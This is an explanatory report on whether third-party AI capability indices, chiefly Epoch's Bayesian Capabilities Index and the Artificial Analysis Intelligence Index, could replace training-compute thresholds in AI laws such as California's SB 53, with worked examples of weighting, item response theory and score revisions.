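# Third-party indices of AI capability as a basis for regulation

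## What a composite capability index is, and why regulators might want one

A composite capability index is a single number that summarises how well an AI model performs across many tests. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the company Artificial Analysis publishes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an in-house variant of Epoch's index and adds unpublished tests of its own.

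The main laws on powerful AI models apply to models whose training used more than a set number of calculations. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below the threshold that California and New York use. If the size of a training run no longer identifies the strongest models, a direct measure of what models can do, such as a capability index, looks like the natural replacement. It is harder to say whether the existing indices are good enough, and the answer may depend on the use.

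### Benchmarks, and why they wear out

An index is built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. GPQA, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. SWE-bench Verified consists of faults in real software, and the score is the percentage the model repairs. Scores are comparable in principle because every model gets the same tasks, but in practice they depend heavily on how the tester words the instructions and how many attempts the model gets. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, describes cases in which models did worse in independent testing than their developers had reported.

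Benchmarks also soon stop being useful, because the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. This is called saturation. According to Stanford HAI, the best model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to close to 100% a year later. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, the leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year.

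When models score close to 100% on a test, small flaws in the test outweigh the differences between the models. If two models score 97% and 98% on a 500-question benchmark, only five questions separate them, so the gap means very little if the answer key is wrong on ten. Stanford HAI reports rates of invalid questions from 2% on one set of mathematics problems to 42% on another, GSM8K. But its chart labels the quantity "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the fifty most suspicious items, so the rate across a whole benchmark is probably lower.

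An aggregator is an organisation that collects or runs benchmarks and publishes a combined score or ranking. A combination of coding, science and computer-use tests measures a wider range of abilities than any one of them, and when one test saturates, the aggregator can add a harder one and continue the series. Some methods can also handle missing results, which are common because developers rarely report results on the same tests. Epoch's method can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, according to the technical notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A combined score is also convenient for legislators, few of whom will read long tables of benchmark results.

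### How to build a composite

Outside AI, governments and international bodies have long built composites to rank countries on things like competitiveness and innovation, and by 2006 one review had counted more than 160 of them. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard manual by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out ten steps, from developing a theoretical framework to presenting the results. Most of the decisions that determine the final number involve choosing components, putting them on a common scale, weighting them and combining them.

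The OECD advises index builders to choose components based on a theory of what they want to measure. This is awkward for AI because there is no agreed definition of general capability, so the choice of benchmarks ends up defining it. An index made mostly of programming tests mostly measures programming, even if its name suggests something broader. Builders also have to decide whether to estimate missing scores or leave out the models that lack them.

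The builder next puts the components on a common scale, since a percentage of questions answered can't be added to a number of hours worked. One usual method, min-max scaling, subtracts the lowest value from each score and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest values. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing yields about 25%. If the builder uses that as the lowest value and 100% as the highest, a model that answers 70% correctly gets (70 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 60%.

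This also requires judgement. The OECD's running example is the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations composite of eight indicators such as patents, internet use and years of schooling. Its developers used logarithms for telephones and electricity, so that each further increase counts for less in countries that already have plenty. That choice is reasonable, but it changes the scores.

Then come the weights. A weight is the share of the composite that one component contributes. In the simplest method of combination the builder multiplies each scaled score by its weight and adds up the results:

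index = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + (weight 3 × score 3), where the weights sum to 1.

In an invented example, models A and B each have scores on three benchmarks, all already on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Coding tasks | Science questions | Hacking exercises | Index with equal weights | Index with weights of 60%, 20% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 30 | 56.7 | 66 |
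| Model B | 60 | 80 | 45 | 61.7 | 61 |

With equal weights, B leads by five points. If the builder gives coding 60% of the total and the other two benchmarks 20% each, A leads by five, even though both models' benchmark scores are unchanged. As long as the other two benchmarks share the remainder equally, the order flips when coding passes about 47% of the total, and no fact about A or B determines whether coding's weight should be above or below that figure. If a law imposed safety duties on any model that scores 65 or more, it would cover A under the coding-heavy weights but neither model under equal weights.

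Adding scores together can also hide what a regulator is looking for. Suppose a third model, C, scores 35 on coding, 35 on science and 95 on hacking. Its equal-weighted index is 55, the lowest of the three, although it is by far the most capable attacker. The OECD warns that composites may disguise serious failings in particular dimensions. One alternative it covers is geometric aggregation, which multiplies the scores together so that a strong result makes up less easily for a weak one. That suits a ranking of countries, where the worry is a neglected weakness, but a regulator concerned with dangerous capabilities is looking for one very high score. Multiplying makes that problem worse, giving C a geometric average of about 49, against 52 for A and 60 for B.

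The OECD attributes the construction of a composite largely to the "craftsmanship of the modeller" and does not claim that any one set of weights is correct. It notes that some statisticians prefer to stop at a list of separate indicators because they regard the weighting as arbitrary. It recommends that builders repeat the calculation with other weights, scales and components, disclose how far the results move, and let readers break the composite back down into its indicators. It sees composites as a way to start discussion and stimulate public interest, which is a much less demanding use than setting a statutory threshold.

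The two best-known AI indices combine benchmark results differently. Staff at Artificial Analysis choose how much each benchmark counts in their index, whereas Epoch uses a statistical model to infer each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together.

### What the law measures now

Current laws mostly rely on compute thresholds, which are legal triggers based on the number of calculations, or FLOP, used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The statutory text, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A developer that trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer", and one with more than $500 million in annual revenue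 is a "large frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, and the most demanding duties fall on the large ones, according to the National Law Review.

New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, while the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with those of California and New York.

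Compute has advantages for a legislator, some of which SB 53 lists. The law requires the California Department of Technology to review its definitions by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, taking into account whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on advance notice because a developer plans a training run around the chips it has, whereas a benchmark score exists only once there is a model to test.

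Compute is harder for outsiders to verify than people tend to assume. Epoch AI keeps a list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it had to estimate the compute for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their benchmark scores, and it marked those estimates as low-precision. It was therefore inferring compute from capability, which is what the law uses compute to approximate.

More seriously, the relation between compute and capability keeps shifting, because better training methods let developers build a stronger model with the same compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned in October 2025 that efficiency gains could leave more capable and riskier models below California's compute threshold. An early hint of this came in March 2025, when Willison (2025) recorded a statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions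 of dollars to train, though later models would be much bigger.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had stayed below the 10^26 FLOP threshold for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his explanation that algorithms have improved so quickly that training compute has become a poor guide to capability. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same disclosure on X at almost the same time and added that it mattered for regulation, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

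*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. Anthropic and SB 53 are therefore counting roughly the same thing, so the threshold can't be defended on the grounds that they count differently. But the word "most" allows for exceptions. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. The evidence therefore shows that the threshold misses some models that advanced the frontier, but not that it misses the strongest ones.

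That is still a serious gap. Under SB 53's wording, a developer that has trained even one model above the compute threshold remains a frontier developer, but the duty to publish a report at deployment applies to frontier models, so releases below the threshold seem to be exempt. A company that never trains a model above the threshold is not covered at all. Kaplan thinks such a company is realistic. According to 机器之心, he argues that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments and synthetic data consume so much of it. SB 53's definition doesn't mention experiments or synthetic data.

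The easy fix is to lower the compute threshold. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. This would probably work for a while. In the backslashN discussion, Nesov guesses that training methods new in 2026 are about three times as compute-efficient. If developers repeated that gain every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Meanwhile, a lower threshold would cover older and weaker systems, such as Claude 3 Opus from 2024, which Epoch AI estimates took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues more generally that a threshold set too broadly burdens relatively benign models.

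A capability index would measure capability directly, but it would not catch every risk that compute misses. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models fell outside SB 53, even though US government testers had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American models. That is a weakness in safeguards, and two models can have the same capability score even if one has weaker safeguards.

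### Four uses of an index

People who want to bring an index into AI policy have different jobs in mind for it, and the jobs make different demands.

The most ambitious use is as a legal trigger, where a legal duty applies once a model's score crosses a set value. A fraction of a point can then decide whether a company has to publish a report or submit to an inspection, and a developer would usually prefer to land just below the line. Companies' own safety frameworks contain a voluntary version, "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises extra safeguards if a model reaches a given capability. In a call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy recounted that sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and warned that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected of them.

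An index could also be used to limit capability growth. According to Kaplan, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" and commit not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Developers would be even more tempted to score low than under a legal trigger, because reaching a limit would require them to stop rather than take on new duties. Pachocki would base the limits mainly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Anthropic favours a combination of measures that includes a composite index.

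Tracking requires only a trend. Researchers and officials want to know whether AI is improving faster than before, so an error in one model's score does little harm if the scale stays steady as new benchmarks replace old ones. The evaluation organisation METR has used the ECI this way to check whether a sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss had come with an equal acceleration in capability, and Radar Digital reports that it had not. Keeping the scale steady is getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

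Anyone can dispute a published index. The alternative is to give evaluators privileged access to a company, but the public may then not see the evidence behind their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of what they had found most informative.

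The last use is comparing companies or countries, where the incentive is reversed because everyone wants to score high. Stanford HAI draws such comparisons from the Arena Leaderboard, which rates models by human votes between pairs of answers. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, 1,503 to 1,464, while Anthropic led xAI by 8 points and xAI led Google by one. The broad claim that the leading American and Chinese models are close could still hold with a fair amount of error in the method, but that much error would make the order of xAI and Google unreliable.

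## The Epoch Capabilities Index: a score inferred by a statistical model

Tracking is the use above that is closest to what Epoch AI designed its index for. The index combines results from 41 benchmarks so that readers can compare models from different years, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that Epoch wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind, which also funded it. In its summary of the paper, Epoch calls it "just an early attempt in stitching AI benchmarks together".

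### Capability, difficulty and slope

The ECI relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners need it when students take different exams, since 60% on a hard exam may be a better result than 80% on an easy one. The method uses all the students' marks together to estimate each student's ability and each exam's difficulty. Epoch treats AI models as the students and benchmarks as the exams.

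Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each AI model has a capability, which Epoch publishes as the model's ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Difficulty uses the same units as capability, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes that point.

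Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
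| Points of capability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model with a capability score of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both benchmarks. On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 is 0.966, and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.966)) gives a predicted score of 0.72. On WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 is 0.368, which gives 0.59. The same five-point rise in capability, from 145 to 150, therefore adds 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only 10 on WeirdML. In a plain average of the two scores, most of the increase would come from ARC-AGI.

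The steeper benchmark, ARC-AGI, also saturates sooner as models improve. By the same formula, models at 170 and 175 would both score above 99% on it, less than half a percentage point apart. On WeirdML they would score about 88% and 91%, a gap that could still be used to distinguish them.

### Weights that nobody sets

Epoch has to estimate both the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties, since neither is known in advance. It starts with a table of scores that has many gaps and looks for the values that best fit those scores.

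An invented example shows how this links two benchmarks. Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 80% on X and 30% on Y. By the formula, the model is about 14 points above X's difficulty and about 8 points below Y's, so Y is about 22 points harder than X. Now suppose a second model has taken only Y and scored 50%. That puts it level with Y's difficulty, about 8 points ahead of the first model, and the formula predicts that it would score about 90% on X.

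With hundreds of models, these links form a chain that reaches back several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives this as the reason for keeping old benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU in the index. These benchmarks are of little use for measuring the newest models, but they connect older models to later ones.

The same equations determine how much each result counts. Every benchmark has its own noise level, which the fit also estimates. If the expected score is p, Epoch sets the typical error of a result at 2 × noise × √(p(1 − p)). The curve at that point rises by slope × p(1 − p) for each extra point of capability. Dividing the error by the rise shows roughly how precisely one result locates a model:

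error in ECI points ≈ 2 × noise / (slope × √(p(1 − p)))

Suppose the noise level is 0.1 for both of Epoch's example benchmarks. A score of 50% on ARC-AGI gives a model's capability to within about 1.9 points on the index, and a score of 50% on WeirdML gives it to within 5. A statistical fit weights each result by the inverse square of its error, so the ARC-AGI result would count for nearly seven times as much. But if the model scores 95% on ARC-AGI, the error grows to about 4.4 points, and the result carries a fifth of the weight it would have at 50%.

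*A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on LessWrong, does a similar calculation with real scores that Epoch collected. In its deliberately simplified model, a score of 50% on the hardest private part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard math problems, implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4.

So no one at Epoch decides that coding should make up a fifth of the index. A benchmark has no single fixed weight, because the same test can provide a lot of information about one model and almost none about another. The index therefore avoids the most obvious kind of arbitrariness in the previous section's invented table, where moving coding's weight past 47% reversed the order of two models.

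The index still depends on judgement, because someone has to choose the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists the general criteria: benchmarks should be diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. People can reasonably disagree about all of these except perhaps the last. The formula also needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch leaves out benchmarks that rate models by wins and losses against each other.

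Even with statistical fitting, the mix of benchmarks defines what an index measures, and Epoch's own breakdowns suggest that the mix affects the top rankings. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports separate scores that Epoch calculates for mathematics and software benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the full index, but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. If the index had included more software benchmarks and fewer mathematical ones, Fable 5.1 might well have come first.

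The statistical approach makes the judgement harder to challenge in one respect. Anyone who thinks a 60% weight for coding is too high can propose another number, whereas showing that the ECI favours coding means arguing about the whole collection of benchmarks and then rerunning the fit. Outsiders can rerun it because Epoch publishes the code.

### The Bayesian version

By November 2026 Epoch had changed how it fits the formula. The original method looked for one best set of values, whereas the new Bayesian method produces a range of plausible values for everything it estimates. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), Epoch made the change to give the uncertainty estimates a sounder basis and to allow direct comparisons between models.

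A Bayesian fit starts from a prior, which is an assumption about how plausible different values are before anyone looks at the data. Epoch's priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a wide range, so they favour no model or developer, and the fit does not use release dates or training compute. The software then draws complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes (4,000 in the standard run), and sets that explain the scores well are drawn more often. A model's ECI is its average capability across these draws. Its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, so if the statistical model is right, there is a 90% probability that the true value lies inside.

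Every draw contains every model, so the probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of draws in which it scores higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%, but the probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72%. A ranking would list Astra above both without showing that the second comparison has a 28% chance of being wrong.

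The published intervals are valid only if the statistical model is right. They account for noisy scores and for AI models with few test results, but not for the choice of benchmarks, or for the possibility that capability isn't a single quantity or that developers have trained for the tests. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the intervals indicate, and nobody has a good way to estimate how much larger.

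Epoch gives a model a score only if it has at least four results between 10% and 90%, after Epoch has put the results on a common scale. This rule excludes, for example, a model that scored 99% on ten easy tests, because its capability could be anywhere above a certain level. Once a model qualifies, Epoch uses all its results, including those close to 0% and 100%.

The formula also doesn't determine the scale. Capability and difficulty affect expected scores only through their difference, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between a model from June 2024 and one from August 2025. These two models' scores have no uncertainty by construction, and every other model's interval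 describes its position relative to them.

That makes the absolute numbers meaningless on their own, as Epoch AI acknowledges. By its rough estimate, a 5-point gain corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

### Why an old model's score changes

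Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new result for one model can change the score of another that nobody has retested. In the invented example, the second model was tested only on benchmark Y. If later results showed that Y was 5 points easier than first estimated, its score would fall by about 5 points.

The anchors can also change a model's score. If new data showed that the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 was 5% larger, and changed nothing else, Epoch would still set that gap at 20 points, so each point would stand for slightly more capability. A model at 174, which is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would drop to about 172. Scores far from the anchors move most, and the newest models get further from them each year as the frontier advances. Epoch says it may revisit the anchors.

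Three Epoch publications give scores for the same models at different times. The earliest is a study of models released up to December 2025, the next uses data from September 1, 2026, and *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page on that model and its rivals, has the latest figures.

| | Study of models to December 2025 | Data from September 1, 2026 | Later page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | 153 |
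| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 150.3 | 151 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 150.0 | 152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.4 | 146.9 | 148 |

The revisions are small. Claude Opus 4.5's new score of 152 is still within its September interval of 148.0 to 152.7. But they moved the model from just behind GPT-5 Pro to just ahead, and from just under 150 to clearly above, which would matter if a law had set a threshold at 150. Newer models' scores can change more. GPT-6 Astra's was 166 in Lee's analysis and 169 by November.

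Some of this may come from the switch to Bayesian fitting, made between the last two columns, though Bogaart and colleagues write that the switch moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Anyone who cites an ECI score ought to give the date of the data as well.

### What Epoch has found with the index

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 8, 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after it. The analysis started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had the highest score when they came out. Two connected straight lines fitted those record scores better than a single line, and the April date is where the two lines meet.

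The size and date of the speed-up are uncertain because the analysis used only 17 points. When Epoch repeated it on resampled data, the plausible range was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the size and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Two lines scored better than one in 80% to 90% of the resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra complexity. Epoch didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, so the data may fit progress that had been accelerating all along equally well.

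Epoch links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. However, OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024, after the plausible range for the change had ended. A later analysis helps explain the mismatch. Using data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. When the first reasoning models appeared, their line started almost 5 points above the other one. The earlier study required its two lines to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump, and the closest fit would have been an earlier bend.

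A more basic objection concerns the scale. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ and argues that the size of its intervals depends on modelling assumptions. The S-shaped curve is one such assumption. With another curve, Epoch would rank models in much the same order but with different distances between them, and a claim that progress has nearly doubled in speed depends on those distances.

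The objection holds for the exact ratio, but it probably doesn't overturn the finding. METR's time horizon is measured in minutes and hours of human work, units that don't depend on a statistical model, and Epoch found that it also accelerated, by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four measures and concluded that several had clearly sped up. It added that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, and benchmarks need checkable answers too, so an index made of benchmarks is likely to show more progress than models have made on work that is hard to grade.

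The record in November 2026 was Claude Fable 5.2's 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's 169. The trend for reasoning models, which rises 14 points a year, predicted about 168 at that date, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend. That is notable, but about one model in twenty should score at or above the top of such an interval even if the trend hasn't changed, and Epoch calculated the trend from scores that predate the new method. Bogaart and colleagues treat the result as one data point, which seems right. The later page on Claude Opus 4.5 already gives the best score of any model as 173, one point lower.

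Errors of this size are tolerable for tracking progress. Claude Fable 5, which had the highest score in the September data, had an interval of about 3 points either way, which is less than three months of progress at the recent rate. But GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point and a half of it, with intervals just as wide, so the order of these models means very little.

### What to do with a perfect score

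Within days of Epoch announcing the new method, Tim H reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (November 17, 2026) that the results depend on a technical choice few readers would notice.

Before fitting its statistical model, Epoch replaces any score above 99.9% with 99.9% and any score below 0.1% with 0.1%, an adjustment statisticians call clipping. Some adjustment is unavoidable because the curve approaches 100% without ever reaching it, so inferring an AI model's capability from a score of exactly 100% would give infinity. The beta distribution, which Epoch uses to describe the noise in scores, also can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%.

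The data give no reason to clip scores at 99.9% rather than at some other value. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, a score of 99% corresponds to a capability 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, 99.9% to 33 points, and 99.99% to 44. A model's fitted score moves much less than this, because the fit allows for noise and also depends on the model's other results. But the clipping point still affects the estimate, and through the joint fit it can also change the benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope, and therefore other models' scores.

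It also ignores the size of the test. A model that gets 50 out of 50 might easily have a true success rate of 98%, whereas 1,000 out of 1,000 is much stronger evidence of a near-perfect rate. Epoch records both as 99.9%. A fit that used the number of questions would avoid this problem. The rule about four informative scores doesn't help, because a model that meets it keeps its perfect scores as well.

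Perfect scores come mostly from strong models on saturated benchmarks, so the choice of clipping point is likely to matter most for the models a regulator would care about. Epoch can reduce the effect by adding harder tests, but it will have to keep adding them. The published intervals treat the clipping point as fixed, so they don't show how much a different one would change the scores.

### Whether one dimension is enough

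The ECI assumes that a single quantity, capability, explains a model's results on every benchmark. If model A has a higher ECI than model B, the formula therefore gives A the higher expected score on every test in the index, and it must treat any benchmark on which B does better as noise.

Some of those reversals are too regular to be noise. Epoch itself found this in "Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness", an analysis that names a second dimension after Anthropic's Claude models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, cites that analysis as evidence that one dimension is not enough even when all the test-takers are AI models. Astra's lead in mathematics and Fable 5.1's lead in software are also consistent with more than one dimension.

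The Policy Lab found a much larger reversal when it added nine levels of human test-taker to the fit, from an average person to a committee of experts. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, but do no better than chance on GPQA's science questions, where even skilled generalists score 22% and the best model scores 95%. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, and no single ranking can put people above those models on puzzles and below them on science.

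So the researchers gave each test-taker four abilities. The fit estimates how much each benchmark draws on each ability, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that a model works through step by step) and "legacy QA" (older question-and-answer tests). In late August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human level on science, but on puzzles they were behind every level except the average person. On agentic tasks, they had roughly caught up with a skilled generalist.

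The four-dimensional version predicted scores that the researchers had held back far better than the one-dimensional version did, but it was much less stable. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, or about six scores per test-taker, so many different sets of abilities could explain the results equally well. At first, repeated runs settled on different dimensions. To make them agree, the researchers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, which moved some forecasts by years. The human lead on legacy QA is an artefact, because nobody has run most of those tests on recent models.

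This is strong evidence that people and AI models don't fit on one scale, but weaker evidence about AI models alone, because the comparison included human scores and the puzzles that people find easy. AI models clearly differ along a second dimension, but the first still captures much of the difference between them, or the ECI wouldn't show such a regular trend. Epoch's choice of one dimension is defensible for tracking, where stability matters more than detail. Publishing separate mathematics and software scores alongside the single score, as Epoch does, is probably a better compromise than a four-dimensional model that needs many extra assumptions.

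Epoch AI states that highly specialised models may receive low scores on the index despite being very capable in their own field. The invented model C from the previous section would do no better on the index than in an equal-weighted average, because the statistical model would treat its hacking results as an odd deviation from an otherwise mediocre record.

Even a model that leads the index may fall short in ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Fable 5.2's score of 174 places it relative to other AI models but doesn't show which jobs it can do, and the scale doesn't mark the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

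## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: a weighted average chosen by people

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted sum, so the calculation is easy to follow. The total depends on which evaluations and weights the company's staff choose, and they changed these often in 2026.

### What version 5.0.1 contains

Artificial Analysis introduced the current version, 5.0.1, in November 2026. It has four categories, each worth 25%, and nine evaluations.

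| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Carry out tasks from multi-week business projects with thousands of source files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source software well enough for its maintainers to accept the change | 15% |
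| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical jobs by typing commands into a terminal | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research workflows in a terminal | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve difficult physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, or decline when unsure | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer questions from a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam | 10% |

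Most of the scores are percentages, so a model that passes 60% of Terminal-Bench 4.0 gets 0.10 × 60, or 6 index points. AA-Omniscience counts twice, with a weight of 10% for the share of correct answers and 5% for avoiding made-up ones. A model that declined every question would get no points for the first but presumably all 5 for the second.

AA-Briefcase needs a conversion because its result is an Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1:

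contribution in index points = 15 × (Elo − 500) / 2000

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its medium setting, has a fixed rating of 1,000 and so gets 15 × 0.25, or 3.75 points. A model rated 1,200 gets 15 × 0.35, or 5.25 points. A rise of 200 Elo therefore adds 1.5 points to the index. By the usual Elo formula, a model that leads another by 200 Elo wins about 76% of their comparisons. A model would need to pass about ten more of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 to gain the same 1.5 points.

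The divisor of 2,000 matters as much as the weight. If the staff had divided by 1,000 instead, the same 200 Elo points would add 3 points to the index, and AA-Briefcase would separate models by twice as much, even though its official weight would still be 15%. Artificial Analysis says it may change these parameters as models improve.

Some of the tests are also small. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, each worth about 0.2 index points, and CritPt has 40 problems, each worth 0.25. Solving five more Terminal-Bench-Science tasks would raise a model's score by just over a point, and the gap between the top two models has sometimes been no larger than that.

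### Nine versions in eleven months

Artificial Analysis published nine versions of the index between January and November 2026. Five of them changed the set of tests substantially.

| Version | Added or upgraded | Dropped | Agents / coding / science / general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |
| 4.1 (June) | New versions of GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench | IFBench | 34 / 24 / 24 / 18 |
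| 4.2 (September) | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | 30 / 20 / 20 / 30 |
| 4.3 (September) | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | τ-Bench | 30 / 20 / 20 / 30 |
| 5.0 (October) | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, a harder CritPt | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, the original Humanity's Last Exam | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |

GDPval-AA, which had the largest weight in version 4.1, tests models on work from 44 occupations. In version 5.0 the company also renamed the agents category "knowledge work". The other four releases (4.1.1, 4.3.1, 4.3.2 and 5.0.1) mostly changed how the company grades answers or calculates ratings.

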